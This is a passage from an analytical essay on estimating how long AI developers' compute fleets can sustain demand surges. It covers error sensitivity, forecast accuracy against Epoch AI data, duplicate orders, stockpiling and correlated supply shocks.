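Losing one 100-megawatt site cut the time the example developer could sustain a surge from 55 days to 26, or to two days if the site held newer chips, because the developer had little spare capacity to begin with. A planner who counts chips that do not exist will overestimate that time in the same way.

### Small errors and thin margins

Epoch AI's central estimate of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Suppose OpenAI needed 1.2 million of them, and its need outgrew its fleet at a net rate of 1.0 a year, after allowing for failures, deliveries and efficiency gains. The endurance formula gives 136 days for the central estimate, 15 days for the smallest fleet and 220 days for the largest. A fleet 28% smaller than the central estimate would therefore have 89% less endurance.

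At this net rate, an error of 1% in the fleet changes endurance by about 3.65 days, whatever the headroom. That is less than 3% of 136 days but a quarter of 15 days. For small errors:

percentage error in endurance ≈ percentage error in fleet ÷ ln(headroom)

An error in the estimated need has the same effect. If OpenAI needed 5% more than the planner thought, each of the three results would fall by 18 days. The smallest fleet was estimated to last only 15 days, so it would already be too small to meet the need.

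Errors in growth are different, because they change endurance by a similar proportion at any headroom. If demand multiplies twice as much in a year as expected (eightfold instead of fourfold, say), the net rate rises by ln 2, or 0.69. If it multiplies half as much, the net rate falls by 0.69:

| Demand growth | Net rate | 1.25 million H100e | 1.74 million H100e | 2.19 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
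| Half as much | 0.31 | 49 days | 442 days | 716 days |
| As expected | 1.00 | 15 days | 136 days | 220 days |
| Twice as much | 1.69 | 9 days | 80 days | 130 days |

A developer knows its own fleet much better than outsiders do, so it can probably ignore most of the spread between the columns, but the spread between the rows still applies.

### Drawing inputs at random

The values in the corners of this table are unlikely, since both inputs would have to be far from their central values at once. A planner can get a more useful range by applying Epoch AI's method for fleets to the endurance formula, drawing every input at random thousands of times.

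Suppose the planner keeps the need at 1.2 million, uses Epoch AI's range for the fleet, and draws net rates centred on 1.0, with 90% of them between 0.5 and 2.0. The central estimate of the fleet's endurance is then about four months, with a 90% range from about two weeks to ten months. In about 3% of the draws, the fleet is too small from the first day, so its endurance is zero.

If new chips will take 90 days to install, the fleet lasts until then in about two thirds of the same draws. A developer deciding whether to rent extra chips may find that fraction more useful than the central estimate.

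This method assumes the inputs vary independently unless the planner links them. A developer whose demand grows quickly may also find it easier to raise money for chips, which would narrow the range of estimates. In a war, demand could jump just as the developer loses chips, which would widen the range.

### AI 2027's compute forecast

How much to trust such ranges depends partly on how accurate earlier forecasts were. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025, came with an unusually detailed forecast of computing. That forecast, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), predicted the world's stock of AI chips in H100e. Epoch AI has since estimated how many chips manufacturers sold.

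| | Dean | Epoch AI | Dean's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.9 million | 24% too high |
| Chips made or sold in 2025 | 11 million | 13 million | 15% too low |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million | 10% too low |
| Leading developer, around end of 2025 | 1.6 million | 1.74 million (OpenAI) | 7% too low |

Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 was good, but two errors partly cancelled out. Dean overestimated the starting number of chips and then underestimated growth. Part of the difference between Dean's starting figure and Epoch AI's arises because Epoch AI's records begin in 2022 and leave out some smaller manufacturers before 2024.

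The error in growth affects endurance more. Dean's figures imply that the stock grew 2.1-fold in 2025, and Dean expected it to grow 2.25-fold a year on average. Epoch AI's figures imply 2.9-fold growth. A developer with 25% headroom and fourfold demand growth that expected its fleet to grow 2.25-fold would have calculated an endurance of 142 days without efficiency gains. With 2.9-fold fleet growth, it would have calculated 253 days.

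The comparison also depends on what "stock" means. Dean called the chips "available" but built the forecast from shipments, so sales are the closest match. If "available" meant already running, the forecast was too high. The overestimate would be about 50% if chips took two quarters to enter service.

Even estimates of the recent past can be far off. Dean estimated that Anthropic had about 360,000 H100e of compute at the end of 2024, but Epoch AI later estimated 209,000, with a range of 145,000 to 298,000. Dean's estimate of 460,000 for OpenAI fell between Epoch AI's two estimates.

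A good compute forecast does not guarantee a good forecast of what the computing achieves. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in which the AI 2027 team graded its own scenario, found that overall AI progress had run at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace.

### Forecasts of electricity

Dean forecast that the world's AI data centres would need 15 gigawatts in 2025, or about 830 watts per H100e. That was probably too low. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts at the end of the year, which is about 1,090 watts per H100e based on Epoch AI's central estimate of OpenAI's fleet. At that rate, the 18 million H100e in Dean's forecast would need nearly 20 gigawatts.

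Epoch AI derived that fleet from OpenAI's power figure, so the fleet estimate is not an independent check. The separate estimate from OpenAI's spending has an even higher central figure, about 1,160 watts, but its range is wide enough to include Dean's 830.

Forecasts based on announced projects tend to be too high. In April 2026, for example, developers were building less than half of the American data-centre capacity they had planned to open that year. Spending plans can also lead to overestimates. In an interview with Dylan Patel, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that four technology companies planned to invest $600 billion in 2026. At yearly rental prices, that sum would pay for nearly 50 gigawatts. Nobody expected that much to open in one year, since much of the money pays for capacity that opens later.

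### When developers misjudge their own demand

A developer has better data about its customers than any outsider, yet Anthropic badly underestimated its growth in early 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had planned for growth of about tenfold in the year, according to Deccan Herald's *Anthropic’s CEO says it could grow by 80 times this year*. Annualized growth in the first quarter was 80-fold. Infobae's *La IA crece más rápido de lo que su propio creador puede* (2026) adds that tenfold was the top of the range Anthropic had prepared for.

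The miss was smaller than those yearly rates suggest. Tenfold growth in a year is 1.8-fold growth in a quarter, and 80-fold growth in a year is threefold growth in a quarter. After one quarter, Anthropic was therefore about 70% above its highest scenario, which was still enough to overwhelm its plans. With 9% attrition and no new chips or efficiency gains, spare chips that would last a developer 90 days at tenfold yearly growth would last 48 days at 80-fold.

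Extrapolating the 80-fold rate would have been a worse mistake, because Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about 12 times that of a year earlier, close to the original plan. Yearly growth rates calculated from short periods are unreliable. For example, annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in three or four months, which implies 123-fold growth a year if it took three months and 37-fold if it took four.

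Buying compute for growth that never comes is more dangerous than running short. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"* reports Amodei's example of a company that buys $1 trillion of computing and then earns only $800 billion. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026), Amodei said that fivefold growth instead of tenfold, or a one-year delay, could bankrupt a developer.

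Anthropic forecasts its computing needs conservatively to avoid overestimating them, according to 界面's *Anthropic CEO回应9000亿美元AI投入承诺* (2026), a Chinese news report. A low forecast is sensible for signing contracts but wrong for estimating how long computing capacity can sustain a surge, because it makes that capacity seem to last longer. A developer needs a second, higher forecast to test how soon it could run short.

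Forecasts of supply can also be wrong. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) points out that capacity may arrive before or after customers want it. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's computing arrangements depend on other companies' financing, buildings or approvals, or include rights to cancel. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027.

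Either SpaceX or Anthropic can end their contracts with 90 days' notice. At full delivery, those contracts would cost almost as much per quarter as Anthropic's entire computing bill in the third quarter of 2026, so a forecast that treats the chips as permanent could greatly overestimate Anthropic's fleet.

### Orders that count the same demand twice

Chip orders seem to be a better guide to future demand than a company's hopes, but they can exaggerate it. A buyer who needs 100,000 chips may order 100,000 from each of two suppliers, planning to cancel whichever order is slower. The order books then show demand for 200,000. Chip buyers did this after the pandemic.

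The other error can occur without duplicate orders. Three suppliers may each build enough capacity to make 100,000 chips because each expects the same developer to choose it. According to Fakti, Sam Altman warned about this in November 2026 and added that there is a limit to how fast developers can open new data centres.

OpenAI's announcements show how hard it is to add up such plans. In 2025, it announced partnerships with Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and Oracle totalling more than 30 gigawatts, according to The Decoder. Oracle provides data centres while the other three provide chips, so the total may count some machines twice. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that OpenAI had committed to 12 gigawatts by 2030.

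Duplicate orders make a developer's wait for chips look longer than it is. If a supplier makes 10,000 chips a month and has orders for 120,000, a new customer seems to face a wait of 12 months. If a third of those orders are duplicates that will be cancelled, the wait is eight months. But the developer can't count on the shorter wait, because it doesn't know which customers will cancel, or when.

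Firm contracts are better evidence than expressions of interest. Micron has contracted more than 75% of its deliveries for its 2027 financial year, Fakti reports, and Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centres, has filled nearly all of its 2027 capacity. Adding the two together could count the same demand twice, because one new data centre may need both memory and optical parts and so appear in both companies' orders.

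### What people do when they expect a shortage

A forecast of a shortage can change how long supplies last, because people who believe it use less, look for substitutes or buy more than they need. Using less and switching to substitutes make supplies last longer, as they did for missiles, masks and helium, while stockpiling makes them run out sooner for everyone else.

Suppose ten companies each use 1,000 spare parts a month and keep one month's supply. After hearing of a shortage, each decides to keep three months' supply and builds it up over two months. Orders double to 20,000 a month, although the companies use no more parts than before. An analyst who mistook those orders for the burn rate would halve the estimate of how long the supply will last. Once the companies have filled their stores, orders drop back to 10,000 a month, and a supplier that expanded to meet the higher orders has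 unused capacity.

The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs* reports that AI companies have reserved much of the world's memory chip output for the next few years. An opinion piece, GamesRadar+'s *If Sam Altman thinks gaming PCs only use RAM 5% of the*, says that a deal with Samsung would give OpenAI 900,000 memory wafers a month, or roughly 40% of world production. That figure is for planned supply, so it does not measure how much OpenAI has received.

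OpenAI may use all of that memory rather than hoard it. Altman argued that memory does more good in a busy data centre than in a personal computer that uses it 5% of the time. But other buyers lose access either way, so a rival that estimated its own deliveries from total world production, without subtracting OpenAI's share, would greatly overestimate them.

These responses also make forecasts hard to grade. If a developer is forecast to run short in 30 days, tightens usage limits and lasts 60, the forecast may still have been right, because it assumed that nothing would change. The planner should write that assumption down beforehand, or any failed forecast can be excused in the same way.

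### Shocks that arrive together

Combs (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman concerned by possible effect of supply chain disruption* that in early February 2026, Altman named global destabilisation and a "mega supply chain disruption" as the main threats to AI's progress. The war with Iran began less than four weeks later, and it both raised demand for computing and threatened supply. Stanley told Congress that military AI use surged while Iran attacked commercial data centres in the Gulf. The fighting also cut supplies of helium, oil and the diesel that most backup generators burn.

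Treating events that can share a cause as independent understates the chance that they happen together. Suppose a demand surge and a supply cut each have a 10% chance in a given year. The chance of both is 1% if they are unrelated, but more than 5% if half of each risk comes from the same possible war.

Together, the shocks also do more damage than their separate effects suggest. Take the fleet of 1.74 million H100e with an endurance of 136 days, and assume that deliveries had been doubling it each year:

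| Shock | Endurance |
|---|---|
| None | 136 days |
| Demand jumps by 20% | 69 days |
| Attacks or blackouts remove 15% of the fleet | 76 days |
| Deliveries stop | 80 days |
| All three | 6 days |

Any one of the shocks alone leaves the developer more than two months to respond, but all three together leave it less than a week, because the first two reduce the headroom and the third makes the rest run out faster.

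Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its services, according to NDTV Profit, so losing chips in a shock would also reduce the income available to replace them.

The leading developers faced nothing like the last row during the Iran war. The military's known use of language models was tiny compared with commercial use, big chip factories kept working, and most of the developers' chips were far from the Gulf. A war over Taiwan would be more dangerous because, in the same week, it could stop most chip deliveries, raise military demand and lead to attacks on power or data centres.

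### Whether the estimates can guide decisions

A sceptic could reasonably conclude that these estimates are too uncertain to use. Managers could justify almost any decision with a range of two weeks to ten months. Anthropic's growth fell outside its planned range within a quarter, and Amodei still says the company's computing needs are difficult to predict, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (2026). A precise number might even do harm if managers trust it and put off buying spare capacity.

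Many decisions don't need a precise estimate. For example, a developer might have enough chips to last between two weeks and ten months (a 90% range) and enough generator fuel for two days. If the grid fails, it should arrange fuel deliveries first, because fuel would run out before chips even at the low end of that range. Better data on chips would not change that decision.

This works less well when the ranges overlap. If chips would last two weeks to ten months and money would last three months to two years, money could run out first. The planner can count how often each input runs out first in the random draws. If chips run out first in 90% of the draws, getting more chips is probably the better use of effort. If the split is close to even, the planner should measure both inputs more carefully before spending much on either.

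The scarcest input can also change. In April 2025, Dean judged that wafer production was very unlikely to limit AI chips over the next three years, partly because some production lines were running at only 70% of capacity. CNAS found that, about a year later, chip production had become the tightest limit on growth. Dean's forecast of the number of chips had held up better than the forecast of what would limit them.

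The sceptic is therefore mostly right about forecasts a year or more ahead, at least as a basis for large fixed contracts. The estimates are more useful for an emergency lasting days or weeks, because the fleet and its fuel can be counted and demand has less time to change unexpectedly. Even then, a developer with very little headroom should not rely on the exact date.

### Making an estimate that others can check

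The planner should first set the level of service to be sustained, since this can affect the estimate more than any measurement. According to *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, a Swedish news report from Dagens PS, only about a quarter of Anthropic's computing serves paying customers. The company could therefore keep a promise to serve only them for far longer than a promise to continue all its current work.

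Estimators should then list their inputs, with dates, units and ranges, and specify whether any fleet figure counts chips sold, installed or running. A developer may not want competitors to see its exact spare capacity, but it can publish its method and share the numbers privately with an auditor or a government. Outsiders can publish everything, as Epoch AI does with its models.

Forecasters should also publish how their predictions turned out. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, put all its numerical predictions and their outcomes in a public spreadsheet. This lets readers check the grading and see which kinds of forecast went wrong.

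Each range needs a scenario, because a forecast like "The fleet will last 136 days" is hard to test without one. A better forecast would be "If deliveries continue at the present rate and we don't tighten usage limits, the fleet will meet all current kinds of demand for two weeks to ten months, with a central estimate of four months." A second scenario could assume that deliveries stop, and a third could add a jump in demand and the loss of a site. The planner should not average the three, because a developer prepares for each one differently.

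Estimates need updating more often when less time is left. A yearly review is useless for a fleet that may last 15 days. Suppose the developer with 136 days of endurance checks again after 30 days. If all has gone as expected, its headroom will have fallen from 1.45 to 1.34, leaving 106 days. If it measures 1.25 instead, the net rate over the month was 1.8, and at that pace it has only 45 days left.
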